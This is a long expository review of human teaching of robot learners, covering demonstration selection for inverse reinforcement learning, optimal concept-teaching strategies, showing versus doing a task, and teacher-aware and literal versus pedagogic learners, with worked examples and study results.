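Some participants in Tasks 2 and 4 assumed that the longest path would be the most informative. A longer path contains more states, but most of them repeat the same information. If the robot walks down a corridor of 20 light squares, its only alternative at each square is to step back, which adds two light squares to the trip. Without discounting, all 20 steps yield the same inequality, that light ground does not have positive reward, so a path of two squares would be just as informative.

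In Task 4, the length of a run is the distance to the goal the robot chooses. A start can be far from both goals but much closer to one of them, so a run from there doesn't show that the diamond is worth more. Choosing a long path does make some sense, though. In Task 1, the algorithm starts from the farthest square with two equally long routes, and long paths are not on the list of mistakes for that task.

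In Tasks 1 and 2 some people started very close to the star. From the square beside it, the robot would step onto the star whether the penalty for dark ground was the same as for light ground or ten times as large. The learner can conclude only that reaching the star at once is at least as good as walking away and coming back. People may have chosen these starts because the demonstration is so clear, but it is clear because every plausible set of weights leads to the same behavior.

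Some people in Task 4 tried to include obstacles in their demonstrations. The learner in this study already knows from its map where the robot can go, and obstacles have no weight in the reward, so a detour around a wall shows nothing about what the robot prefers. The participant who wanted the robot to be "ready" seems to have imagined a trainee who needs practice with difficult terrain. Including obstacles would have been reasonable for a learner that copies actions directly, because each new square in a demonstration shows it what to do there.

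In Tasks 3 and 4, some people gave too few demonstrations. The learner needs to see a run to each goal to distinguish liking one from avoiding the other. The instructions may have contributed to this mistake. Participants were asked to use as few examples as possible, and the prize also rewarded using fewer, so anyone who took this literally had a reason to stop after one.

Besides these four mistakes, there was a near miss in Task 2. Three guided people started in the bottom left corner, and from there the robot passes a junction between the long light route and the short dark one. Cakmak and Lopes call these runs relatively informative. To a person watching, the robot appears to reject the whole dark route, but the learner considers only single-step deviations. If the lower dark square is the first one on the short route, as their description suggests, a robot that stepped onto it would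 turn around and take the light route anyway. So the inequality at the junction shows at most that dark ground is no better than light, not that it is bad enough to justify the long way around.

Starting on the lower dark square does show this, because the alternative step there leads farther along the dark route. Four people chose that square, none of them in the natural group, though it is an odd place to begin a lesson about avoiding dark ground. The published averages also suggest that the runs through the junction were less useful than they looked, since all six non-optimal guided participants seem to have left about half of the weights.

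### Limits of the study

With only ten people per group and scores this spread out, a comparison of two groups has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.23 or larger, by my calculation. In Tasks 1 and 3, the whole gap between natural teaching and the algorithm was smaller than that. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that advice helps on average across the four tasks, but poor evidence about which tasks it helps with.

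In Tasks 3 and 4, the remaining-uncertainty score also depends on both where the demonstrations start and how many there are, and Cakmak and Lopes don't report how many demonstrations people gave. A participant who submitted many runs from haphazard starts could have scored better than one who chose two starts carefully. The count of optimal teachers doesn't have this problem, because it includes only participants who gave the same small set that the algorithm chose.

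Nobody measured how the robot would have acted after these lessons. In the simulations with random starts, though, even learners with very few random demonstrations apparently acted correctly in most squares, since Cakmak and Lopes plotted the share of correct actions on an axis that starts at about 80%. If the same holds for the participants' learners, leaving half of the weights open might have caused only a few wrong turns. Those could still be serious in Task 2, where a wrong turn might take the robot across ground with ten times the penalty. Cakmak and Lopes could have settled this by running the learner on each participant's demonstrations, since they already had the program.

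The results also apply to one kind of learner, which takes each action as a strict preference and ignores the fact that somebody selected the demonstration. Cakmak and Thomaz make this point about their own related experiments, where people's examples fell short for the learners they tested but may have been optimal for some other learner. They suggest that the examples fell short because people don't know how the program learns and tend to assume that it learns as a person would. Explaining the algorithm might help, but they judge that this would take too long and that most people would still struggle to work out the best examples.

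Brown and Niekum built a learner that assumes the teacher chose demonstrations to be informative. It checks whether a demonstration is optimal under a candidate reward, then compares it with the demonstrations a good teacher would have given for that reward. If the difference is large, it judges the reward less likely. In their example, a robot moves along a row of orange, white and black squares. A single run is consistent with several policies, and an ordinary learner treats them all as equally likely. Their learner favors the policy that treats orange and black as equally good and better than white, because a teacher with other preferences would have shown a different run. In a simulated ball-sorting task with demonstrations chosen by their set cover algorithm, it learned faster than the ordinary version.

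To support their assumption that teachers choose informative demonstrations, Brown and Niekum cite earlier research in which people gave highly informative ones. The 2012 results are a reason for caution, since 35 of the 40 people without advice did not give the best set. If one of them had taught Task 2 from a square beside the star, a learner that made this assumption might have concluded that dark ground didn't matter, because it would expect a teacher who cared about dark ground to show that. Brown and Niekum's method has a setting for how much to trust the teacher's selection, and at zero it behaves like an ordinary learner. The 2012 study suggests that this setting should be low for untrained people, and perhaps somewhat higher for people given advice.

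Cakmak writes that she based the advice on the idea behind the algorithm and on the kinds of demonstrations it had produced, and her examples were the solutions to these same four tasks. The advice never mentions a particular square or goal, and she and Lopes take its success on all four tasks as a sign that it is generic. But they did not test it on a map they hadn't seen when they wrote it. They also compared a paragraph of explanation with a single line, so some of the benefit could have come from giving people more to think about before they clicked. A third group given an equally long paragraph on another aspect of the task would have separated that effect from the effect of the advice.

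## Teaching concepts by example: how well people follow an optimal strategy

Two years before the navigation study, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) tried teaching guidance on a simpler problem. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, people taught a robot which objects belong to a category. The teacher shows an object and says whether it belongs, so the only decision is which object to show next. As with demonstrations, every example rules out some of the possibilities still open to the learner. For some kinds of category, though, theorists know the smallest possible teaching set exactly, whereas Cakmak and Lopes had only a greedy approximation for their maps. The optimal strategy also fits into a few written steps, so researchers can give it to people and test whether they can follow it.

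### Five examples for a house

Simon, a robot with a head, a torso and two arms, looked at pairs of paper cutouts placed one above the other. Each piece was pink, green, yellow or orange; a square, a triangle or a circle; and large or small, so a pair had six features. A "house" was any pair with a pink triangle on top and a square below. Its three relevant features were the color and shape of the top piece and the shape of the bottom piece, and the other three could take any value. A rule like this, which requires several features to have particular values, is called a conjunction.

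For a rule of this kind, the teaching dimension is the number of examples needed to leave a single candidate. For a whole class of concepts, it is the number that the hardest one needs. Goldman and Kearns worked it out for conjunctions in 1995. For a rule with r relevant features out of n, it is

min(r + 2, n + 1).

The house has r = 3 and n = 6, so it takes five examples. The teacher shows any house, then another house in which every irrelevant feature has changed, and then one non-house for each relevant feature, with only that feature wrong. One such sequence is:

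| Example | Top piece | Bottom piece | House? | Candidate rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large pink triangle | large yellow square | yes | 64 |
| 2 | small pink triangle | small green square | yes | 8 |
| 3 | small orange triangle | small green square | no | 4 |
| 4 | small pink circle | small green square | no | 2 |
| 5 | small pink triangle | small green circle | no | 1 |

After one house, the rule may or may not require each of its six feature values, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. The second house differs from the first in three features, and none of those can be required, so 2³ = 8 rules remain. The orange triangle then shows that the top has to be pink, since nothing else about that pair could stop it from being a house. This eliminates the four rules that don't require pink.

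A negative example eliminates fewer rules if more than one relevant feature is wrong. Suppose the third example had an orange circle on top. The learner could conclude only that color or shape matters, which eliminates two of the eight rules instead of four. If all three relevant features are wrong, the example eliminates only the rule that accepts everything, so the most obvious non-houses are the least useful examples. The teacher also needs a separate negative example for each relevant feature. A rule that is correct except that it leaves out pink gives the wrong answer only for objects whose top color is the one thing wrong, so the teacher has to show one of those, and the same holds for the other relevant features.

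### How people taught the house

In the first of the 2010 experiments, 24 people taught the robot Simon what a house was, with no advice on how to teach. They could also test Simon by asking whether a pair was a house. Twenty-two began with an example of a house, but only six had narrowed the rules down to one by the time they stopped. Those six used 10.7 examples on average, about twice the optimal number. Only two of the 24 gave the best possible second house, which changes all three irrelevant features. Most positive examples eliminated some rules, but only about a third of the negative ones were as informative as they could be.

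The 25% figure understates how well people taught in practice. Simon answered questions by majority vote among the remaining rules, and 14 of the 24 people taught it well enough to sort every pair correctly. With the optimal sequence, it can do so after the two houses, before it has seen any negative example. A teacher who kept getting right answers had little reason to continue, and Cakmak and Thomaz point out that it is hard to find the few objects that would still distinguish between the remaining rules.

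Another 20 people taught the house to a virtual Simon on a screen, then a second concept, an "ice cream" with a circle on top of a yellow triangle. Before teaching the second concept, half of them read a request to use as few examples and questions as possible. The mix of good and bad examples hardly changed, so lack of effort was not the main problem.

The other ten read a three-step description of the optimal strategy, and the experimenter answered their questions. Seven of them gave good positive examples, but only one finished in five examples and only three narrowed the rules down to one. Their early teaching was much better, though. Cakmak and Thomaz scored how well the robot sorted objects on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the first five examples. The score was 0.42 for people teaching the house unaided, 0.52 for those asked to be brief and 0.72 for those who had read the strategy,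 against 0.82 for optimal teaching.

### Step-by-step guidance for faces

The 2010 comparison had only ten people in each group. In the first of their 2014 experiments, Cakmak and Thomaz recruited 160 people through Mechanical Turk to teach a category of cartoon faces. Participants built each face by choosing between two values for each of 8 or 16 features, such as brow shape. An angry face, for example, needed raised outer brows and a downturned mouth. The program highlighted the relevant features and labeled every face correctly. Half the participants received the optimal strategy as written steps. The others received no advice but could earn extra pay for training the best robot with the fewest examples.

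| | Unaided | Step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the category | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Taught optimally | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Average accuracy after the optimal number of examples | 0.39 | 0.82 |

The learner classified a face only when all the remaining rules agreed and otherwise replied "Not sure," so it never made a mistake. An accuracy of 0.39 therefore means that it was unsure about the other 61% of faces. This test is stricter than Simon's majority vote, so missing negatives lower accuracy more. The size of the effect also depends on the category. If only the last negative is missing, the learner is unsure about a quarter of all faces when two features are relevant, but about only 0.4% when eight are.

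Optimal teaching reaches an accuracy of 1, so the guidance closed 70% of the gap between unaided and optimal teaching. That is more than the advice did on any of the four maps, although the measures differ. The improvement was also more widespread. Among teachers who weren't optimal, accuracy averaged about 0.77 with guidance and 0.38 without it, while on the maps the advice did little for people who missed the best demonstrations. Instructions that spell out each move can evidently help people who don't follow them perfectly.

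### Why people fail at the negative examples

To give a good second positive example, a person has to change everything that doesn't matter, and they only have to do this once. For the negative examples, they have to repeat a careful operation, keep track of which features they have already covered, and return to a correct example each time.

After reading the strategy, the 2010 participants changed only one relevant feature at a time, but they often changed the same one again. For example, a teacher might replace the yellow triangle of the ice cream with a green one and then with a pink one. The learner already knows from the green triangle that color matters, so the pink one adds nothing. Negative examples with too many differences fell from 21% of all examples to 3%, while negative examples that added nothing rose from 19% to 34%.

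This mistake was impossible with the faces because each feature had only two values, but 39 of the 80 guided teachers still never identified the category. Fourteen reported difficulty following the steps, all with the negatives. One wrote that "readjusting the face to the original state was difficult." If a teacher makes one relevant feature wrong and forgets to change it back, every later negative contains an error that the learner already recognizes, so none of them eliminates any more rules.

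Most people who made mistakes didn't notice them. Of the 80 guided teachers, 57 reported no problems but only 17 taught optimally, so at least 40 gave a sequence that was too long or incomplete without reporting a problem. This also casts doubt on the filter in the navigation study, which removed people who said they hadn't understood the advice, because someone can find instructions clear and still not follow them.

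Cakmak and Thomaz suggest an interface that stores earlier examples so that teachers don't have to rebuild them. They also suggest that the person give the two positive examples, which people do well, and that the learner then ask about the remaining features one at a time. This takes no more examples than the optimal strategy.

Many unaided teachers changed irrelevant features one at a time, which would make sense for a human pupil, who might lose track if eight things changed at once. When asked how they had taught, 18 of the 80 unaided participants described at least two steps of the optimal strategy, so ignorance of it doesn't fully explain how the group taught.

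### Rules of thumb

Cakmak and Thomaz also gave 40 more people a rule of thumb for the face task, similar to the advice in the navigation study. These teachers were told to make the angry faces as different from one another as possible and to choose non-angry faces that were almost angry. The researchers compared them with the groups from the first experiment.

The rule correctly describes every example in the optimal sequence. People who followed it taught better than unaided people but worse than those with step-by-step guidance, mainly because the rule doesn't specify how many examples to give or when to stop. One participant asked, "how many different faces were we supposed to show R2D2?", referring to the robot. When eight features were relevant, people using the rule took slightly longer than unaided teachers and asked the robot more questions. "Almost angry" also doesn't make clear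 that the teacher should cover each relevant feature once, which the learner needs.

Two further experiments, with 40 people each, used a nearest-neighbor learner, which stores the examples and gives a new item the label of the most similar one. In one, people taught it to recognize polar bears by choosing from 50 photographs. When they were advised to choose varied pictures that were easy to confuse with the other category, the learner was significantly more accurate after five examples (p = 0.046), although it was nearly perfect by the end with or without the advice. Unaided teachers mostly chose a few typical polar bears, while guided teachers chose more animals in snow. Guided teachers also often chose a particular panda that people would consider a borderline case, but that isn't one for a program that compares only colors. In the other experiment, people drew Greek letters with a mouse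 to teach the system to recognize an alpha, and the advice raised the final accuracy significantly and shortened the teaching.

In both experiments, unaided teachers often used typical examples. Like the navigation participants who started beside the star, they seem to have preferred clear cases.

### Starting from the extremes

In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) studied this preference directly and argued that it can be rational. They asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler from least to most graspable and labeled each one. They then taught the robot by holding up as few of the photographs as they thought necessary. The best teaching set for a cut-off on a line is the two examples closest to it, one on each side, as in the example from Zhu and colleagues. Nobody started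 with that pair; twenty people began with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five with something else. Most of them explained that they wanted to start with clear examples.

Fourteen people followed what Khan and colleagues call the extreme strategy, starting at the two ends and working toward the cut-off. Another 14 moved along the line in one direction, and three showed only graspable objects. The robot wasn't learning and gave no feedback, so participants got no sign of when they had shown enough.

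To explain the extreme strategy, Khan and colleagues assume that the learner doesn't know which feature matters. A toothbrush and a building differ in graspability but also in color, material and many other ways. At each step, the learner picks at random a rule that is consistent with the examples, and each rule is a cut-off on a single feature. The teacher wants to minimize the expected error after every example, not only at the end. Suppose all features run from 0 to 1, the true cut-off is in the middle, and the teacher shows one positive and one negative example at equal distances from it. If w is the gap between them on the relevant feature and c is the sum of their gaps on all the irrelevant ones, then

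expected error = (w² + 2c) / (4(w + c)).

Without irrelevant features, c is zero and the error is w/4, so the teacher should make the gap as small as possible. With irrelevant features, a pair right at the cut-off is a poor start. Almost no rules about the relevant feature fit such a pair, so the learner nearly always picks a rule about an irrelevant feature and is wrong half the time. The best gap is w = √(c² + 2c) − c, which approaches 1, the full length of the scale, as c grows.

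With ten features in all, c averages 3 and the best gap is 0.87. As the teacher adds examples, fewer irrelevant features happen to separate the positives from the negatives, so the best gap shrinks to about 0.65 after four examples, 0.39 after six and 0.21 after eight. The people who used the extreme strategy narrowed their gap similarly.

This shows that starting from the extremes can be optimal for some learner, but not that people do it for this reason. The benefit at the start is also small. With ten features, the best first pair lowers the expected error only from 50% to 44%. But the theory makes a testable prediction that teachers should start at the cut-off if nothing else varies.

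Cakmak ran a close version of this test with 40 people and pictures of eggs that varied only from smooth to spiky. The optimal set was again two examples, the spikiest bird egg and the smoothest snake egg. Only two of 20 unaided teachers gave that pair. Some of the others began at the extremes and some nearer the cut-off. This mix gives the theory little support, unless people assumed that the robot was also considering something besides spikiness.

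The other 20 read instructions to show exactly those two eggs, and 14 reported no problems with the instructions. Five showed exactly those eggs. The rest generally came closer to the cut-off than unaided teachers, but the difference in the learner's error after two examples fell just short of significance (p = 0.058).

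## Showing a task versus doing it: how people change their paths when they teach

In the 2012 navigation study, participants chose only where each path began, and the program drew the rest. People teaching outside such an experiment also control the movement, so they can repeat a step or take a longer route to make a point. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) studied this freedom in *Showing versus Doing* by fixing the start and letting the teacher choose the path. They use the example of cooking a chicken, where someone making dinner just washes their hands after touching the raw meat, but someone teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees it. They ask how showing a task differs from doing it, and whether an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program learns more from people who are showing.

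### A teacher who anticipates the observer

The model starts with a person who is only doing the task and sometimes makes mistakes, as in the first section's softer assumption that teachers are fallible. The probability that a person pursuing reward R would take path j, written P_do(j | R), is the product of the probabilities of all the actions along that path.

An observer who sees the path reasons backward with Bayes' rule. If all the candidate rewards are equally likely at the outset, then

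P_observe(R | j) = P_do(j | R) / (sum of P_do(j | R′) over all candidate rewards R′).

A teacher should choose examples that make the observer believe the right thing. To teach the idea of even numbers, for instance, 2, 18 and 202 are better examples than 2, 2 and 2, although a random draw of three even numbers is equally likely to produce either set. For demonstrations, Ho and colleagues write this as

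P_show(j | R) = P_observe(R | j)^α / (sum of P_observe(R | j′)^α over all paths j′).

The sum covers a finite list of paths. Each is shorter than a maximum length, and a person doing the task would take it with at least some minimum probability under one of the rewards.

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors more informative paths. If one path leaves the observer r times as confident in the truth as another, the teacher is r^α times as likely to take it. At α = 0 the teacher picks paths at random, and as α grows the teacher comes to choose only the most informative one.

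The paper proves a simple case with two goals. Suppose a person starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three squares wide and two high, with goal X in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right. They can reach X by an outer path, left and then up, or by an inner path, up and then left. With invented numbers, suppose a person doing the task makes each of the two sensible first moves 45% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time, and makes the correct second move 90% of the time.

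Someone who wants X is equally likely to take either path (40.5%). Someone who wants Y would end up at X by the inner path 4.5% of the time, since it takes only one slip, and by the outer path 1% of the time, since that takes two. So the observer is 90% sure of X after the inner path and 97.6% sure after the outer one. If the teacher chooses among the four two-step paths that end at a goal, α has this effect:

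| α | Outer path to X | Inner path to X | Either path to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 49% | 45% | 6% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| 50 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

Ho and colleagues used α = 1 for the predictions in their first experiment. In this example, a teacher with that setting barely prefers the outer path and goes to the wrong goal about one time in sixteen. The outer path is better only because the observer allows for mistakes. If the observer assumed that people never make mistakes, the observer would be certain of X after either path, and the teacher would have no reason to prefer one.

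### Teaching a goal

Sixty people on Mechanical Turk took part in the first experiment, and 59 were included in the analysis. They moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group was told where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group was told, "Show your partner that the reward is at [location]," and their bonus depended on how well a partner who saw their path would do.

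For two of the goals, one approach was more revealing of the goal than the other. For example, if the goal was up and to the right, going right first was also consistent with a different goal. People in the showing group took the more revealing approach in 61% of tries on average (1.82 of 3), compared with 35% (1.05 of 3) in the doing group (p < 0.001). Even so, people who were trying to show the goal took the less revealing path about 40% of the time.

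The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people showing the task zigzagged toward that goal more often than people doing the task. This may be because a staircase of small steps looks like heading straight for a target.

A path that ends at a goal already identifies the goal, so it is unclear how much this extra care would help anyone. The NIPS reviews of the submission (2016) include this objection, and the paper doesn't report whether the partners did better. The second experiment is stronger on this point because its observers still had something to work out.

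### Teaching which colors are safe

The grid in the second experiment had white squares, a yellow goal, and squares in orange, purple and cyan. Each of these three colors could be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes eight possible combinations. Another sixty people took part, and 58 remained in the analysis, 29 in each group. Everyone first practiced with all eight combinations, learning by trial and error which colors were dangerous and then applying this on a new grid, so the teachers had recently been learners in the same task.

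In the main part, everyone read in the instructions which colors were safe. The doing group just collected points. The showing group also collected points, but they read that another person would watch their path and use it on a different grid, and that this person's points would count toward their own bonus.

The efficient route might cross only orange squares, in which case an observer would learn only that orange is safe, leaving four of the eight possible rewards. If the teacher also crosses purple, two are left, and skipping only cyan suggests that cyan is dangerous. People in the showing group likewise visited a greater variety of colors than those in the doing group. Once they had reached a colored square, they stayed on color for 87% of their moves, against 82% in the doing group. The largest difference was in returning to squares they had already visited, which the showing group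 did 1.38 times per round on average and the doing group 0.10 times. People in the showing group often went back and forth across the border between two safe colors.

The two groups earned about the same number of points (p = 0.80). As a NIPS reviewer had pointed out, steps didn't lose points, so a long path over safe squares scored the same as a short one. The experiment shows that people will deliberately lengthen a path to teach when doing so loses them no points and takes only a little more time.

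Another reviewer wondered whether people in the showing group were just behaving more randomly. The published paper tests this by fitting the doing model's level of randomness to the data. Even then, the pedagogical model fits the showing group better than the doing model does, while the doing model fits the doing group better. The best-fitting α was 1 for five of the eight rewards and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three.

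To test whether a program would learn better from showing paths, Ho and colleagues gave both kinds of path to Maximum Likelihood IRL, an existing algorithm that adjusts the feature weights to make the observed path as probable as possible. The algorithm does not assume that paths are chosen to teach. It learned weights closer to the true ones from showing paths than from doing paths, whether the paths came from people or simulated teachers. The paper gives the distances only in a graph.

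### How much better observers learned

*Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) revised the model so that the teacher plans step by step. Each step earns its usual points plus κ times the increase in the observer's belief in the true reward, where κ sets how much teaching matters compared with points. In the original formula, a path's cost had almost no influence. The revised model also accounts for the loops, because each extra crossing between two safe colors can raise the observer's confidence a little more. Refitting the 2016 data, the researchers could reject the pure doing model for seven of the eight rewards in the showing group and for one in the doing group.

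They then showed all 464 demonstrations, eight from each of the 58 people, to new participants, who judged whether each color was safe. Each observer saw one demonstration. Half of the observers were also told that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colors were safe.

Observers got more colors right when they watched showing paths than when they watched doing paths. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2021), in *Communication in Action*, describe this as a 1.5-fold increase in accuracy, but the figure is an odds ratio. If observers of doing paths had got 80% of the colors right, observers of showing paths would have got about 86%. Knowing that the partner was trying to teach raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14, which would increase accuracy from 80% to about 82%. The way the teacher moved therefore mattered a good deal more than whether the observer expected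 to be taught.

The 2021 paper also deals with the problem of free detours, using a second task in which 80 people had to reach a goal worth 50 points. Players lost one point for each step and ten for landing on a red square. Green "jumper" squares sometimes threw the player two squares forward instead of one, which could carry them over a red square. Strong jumpers did this three quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter of the time, and the type varied between rounds. The 41 people in the showing group won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell if the jumpers were strong or weak.

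These teachers made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the 39 people who were just playing, although this lowered their scores. The odds that a jump risked landing on red were also about 2.7 times as high for the teachers. A risky jump is informative even when it fails, since nobody would try to clear a red square on a weak jumper if they could avoid it. Ho and colleagues compared two simulated teachers, one who expected the observer to reason about intentions and one who expected the observer only to count how often jumps succeeded. Only the first took more risky jumps than a player who wasn't teaching.

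A new group of 320 observers had more than twice the odds of identifying the jumpers correctly when they watched people showing the task rather than just doing it. Telling the observers that they were being taught made no difference.

### Why people look better here than in 2012

In the 2012 study, 35 of the 40 people without advice failed to find the best teaching set. In the 2016 study, people without advice taught much as a model of good teaching predicted. These findings are compatible because the studies gave people different options and compared their teaching with different standards.

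A teacher who controls the path can show that a color is safe by walking over it, but one who can only pick a starting square has to find the point where preferences switch. The lesson was also simpler in the 2016 study, where observers needed to know which of three colors were bad. The learner in Task 2 of the 2012 study needed to know roughly how much worse dark ground was than light.

Letting the people in 2012 move freely wouldn't necessarily have helped. Every square on their maps carried a penalty, so a deliberate detour would have been a mistake under the true weights. A learner that treats each action as a strict preference would then have ruled those weights out. A teacher can safely take a detour to make a point only if extra steps carry no penalty or the learner allows for imperfect behavior.

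The two studies differ even more in what they compared people with. Ho and colleagues compared people who were showing a task with people who were only doing it, rather than with a computed teaching set, and then tested which probabilistic model fitted each group. The model of showing has no smallest set, and the researchers chose α to fit what people did, so a lower α could fit people who were poor at finding informative paths. With α at 1, as it was for most of the rewards, the model describes teachers who lean toward informative paths but often take others. We can't compute how much of the gap to optimal teaching people closed, because nobody worked out how well the best possible path would have taught. The 2012 study had no group that was only doing the task. People may well teach better when they are trying to teach than when they are only doing the task, and still teach much worse than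 they could.

### A learner that expects to be taught

Brown and Niekum built a learner that treats the teacher's choice of demonstrations as evidence, and in simulation it learned faster than an ordinary learner. The Ho studies tested the same idea on human and simulated observers. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) built another such learner in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* and had people teach it.

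The ordinary learner in their study adjusts its estimates slightly after each example to make that example more likely. Yuan and colleagues' learner does the same, then compares the example with the others the teacher could have chosen and moves its estimates toward values that would make a helpful teacher prefer the one it received. As in Brown and Niekum's method, a setting determines how strongly it trusts the teacher's selection.

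Twenty university students each taught the rewards for five 5-by-5 maps, where every square was good, bad or neutral. At each step the program drew arrows on ten random squares, and the student picked the arrow they thought would help the learner most. The screen showed the learner's current estimate of each square's reward and the moves it would make. Each student taught both kinds of learner on every map, in random order and from the same starting estimates.

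The teacher-aware learner ended up closer to the true rewards, behaved more like an ideal agent and collected more reward (p < 0.01 on every measure). It makes an extra adjustment after each example, so it might have learned faster simply by changing its estimates more. Yuan and colleagues ruled this out by testing it with a teacher who chose arrows at random. With that teacher, the aware learner had no advantage and its results varied much more, because it treated the random choices as informative.

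The students taught the aware learner less well than a computed teacher did, and that teacher is greedy, so it isn't strictly optimal either. The students' task was easier than the one in 2012 because they chose from ten options instead of a whole map and could see what the learner still had wrong. Both differences probably made their choices more informative, and therefore more trustworthy, than those of people who got no feedback.

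### When the learner is wrong about being taught

The random teacher is an extreme case of a more general problem. A person in front of a robot may just be doing the task, and a robot that assumes they are teaching will then draw conclusions they never intended. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examined this problem with the 2016 color data.

Their example is a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is only going somewhere is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees someone walk on the pavement. If it assumes that the person is just walking, it should believe with probability 2/3 that grass is forbidden. If it assumes that the person is teaching, it becomes certain, since a teacher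 would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was just walking, that certainty is unfounded, and no later evidence can undo it.

Milli and Dragan call a robot literal if it assumes that people are doing the task, and pedagogic if it assumes that they are teaching. They prove that a literal robot with a person who teaches always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a person who doesn't. The argument has three steps:

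1. Teaching is by definition an improvement aimed at the literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a doer.
2. The literal robot is the best possible response to a doer, so a pedagogic robot paired with a doer can't do better than a literal one.
3. Putting the two together, the literal robot's mismatch is never worse than the pedagogic robot's.

If a robot has to guess whether a person is teaching a task or just doing it, it is safer to assume the person is just doing it. In theory, the pedagogic robot still does better when the person teaches the way the robot assumes.

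The human data did not support this last part. Milli and Dragan gave both robots the 2016 demonstrations, using the model from the 2018 paper with the settings that had matched people best. They counted how often each robot's best guess among the eight rewards was the true one. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were doing than the literal robot did with people who were showing, consistent with the theorem. But the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic robot with people who were showing.

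One explanation is that some of the people asked to show the task just did it. The literal model fit 89.7% of the doing group better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the showing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught and the rest just did the task, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

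A more accurate model of people did not improve the robot's guesses when Milli and Dragan tried one. In their model, each person sometimes acts like a teacher and sometimes like a doer. It predicted the showing group's behavior far better than models that treated people as only teachers or only doers.

They explain why with a small example. Suppose people with goal 1 or goal 2 act in one of three ways, and the middle way fits both goals. In nine invented observations, one of the three people with goal 1 takes the middle way, and so do two of the six with goal 2. A model with the correct rate, one third for each goal, gives the two goals equal probability when someone takes the middle way. A model that wrongly puts the second rate at two thirds predicts behavior less well, but it favors goal 2 in these cases, which is correct two times out of three. The joint probability of the correct goals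 is 0.148 under the worse model and 0.125 under the better one. The paper's formula has one factor too many, which would reverse the order. The worse model infers the goals better because the learner assumes that they are equally common when goal 2 is twice as common in the data, so one error offsets the other.

The robot and Yuan's learner had different things to infer, so these results do not necessarily conflict with the gains that Yuan and colleagues found. Yuan's learner knew exactly which ten arrows the student could have picked, so it could tell what the student had passed over. A robot watching a free path has to guess how a person would have bent it to teach something else, and that guess depends on a detailed model of human teaching. The human observers in the 2021 study fall between these two learners. Expecting to be taught helped them slightly, and the researchers found no sign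 that the benefit depended on whether the path came from someone who was showing the task (p = 0.52).

Ho and colleagues also simulated an observer that isn't sure whether it is being taught and infers both this and the reward from the path. It judged showing paths more likely to be intentional and learned more from them than from doing paths. Such an observer would be a natural compromise for a robot, though Milli and Dragan's results with mixed models suggest testing it on real people's paths first.

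Milli and Dragan propose focusing on the human teacher, by helping people to teach and by building robots simple enough to be easy to teach. In their tests, the literal robot already identified the reward more often from people who had tried to show it than from people who had only done the task.

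## Teaching a robot arm: which situations novices leave out

People who teach a real robot usually can't see what it still has wrong, unlike the students who taught with arrows in Yuan and colleagues' study. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, studied people in this position, who taught a robot arm by moving it through the task by hand. The teachers chose where each demonstration began or which object it involved, what path the arm took, and when to stop.

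### A teacher who has to guess what the robot knows

In Sena and Howard's model, the task space B contains every run the robot should be able to perform, such as taking any plant in a tray to a bin. The teacher gives a small set of demonstrations, b, which a learning algorithm turns into a controller. R is the set of everything the robot would do in any situation using that controller. Teaching is complete when R contains all of B.

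The teacher can't see R. At best, they watch the robot make a few attempts and estimate R from these and what they already believe about robots. They then choose the next demonstration to fill the gap they think remains, and stop when they think there is none. A teacher who overestimates the robot stops too early, and one who underestimates it keeps showing things it can already do. Sena and Howard conclude that someone can help by showing the teacher more revealing attempts, or by correcting the teacher's expectations with rules or training.

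### Efficacy and efficiency

Teaching efficacy is the share of the task that the robot can handle after the lesson, and teaching efficiency is that share divided by the number of demonstrations:

efficacy = |R ∩ B| / |B|

efficiency = efficacy / |b|

The bars stand for the number of items in a set. Anything the robot learns outside the task, such as how to pick up a plant just beyond the edge of the tray, does not affect the score. Since a robot arm can start from infinitely many positions, Sena and Howard approximate B with a fixed list of test cases.

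Suppose three invented teachers each teach a robot that has to succeed from 140 starting points:

| Teacher | Demonstrations | Starts the robot can handle | Efficacy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 42 | 30% | 30% |
| B | 5 | 84 | 60% | 12% |
| C | 8 | 133 | 95% | 12% |

Only C's robot is of much use, but C is no more efficient than B and much less efficient than A. The first demonstration usually teaches the most, so people who stop early tend to score higher on efficiency. An efficiency score means little unless one also knows the efficacy.

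Efficacy has an advantage over remaining uncertainty because it measures what the robot can do. But Sena and Howard don't compute a smallest teaching set for either of their tasks, so there is no optimal set to compare it with. They argue that finding the best possible teaching may be impossible for real robot tasks. An efficiency of 100% would require one demonstration to teach everything, which may also be impossible.

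### What a bad demonstration does to the skill

The effect of a poor demonstration depends on the learner. Sena and Howard used a task-parameterized Gaussian mixture model, which describes each movement relative to several reference points. In the plant task these are the arm's starting position, the plant and the bin. For each reference point, the model computes the average movement and how much the demonstrations vary around it. To plan a new movement, it combines these descriptions, giving the most weight to those in which the demonstrations agree most closely.

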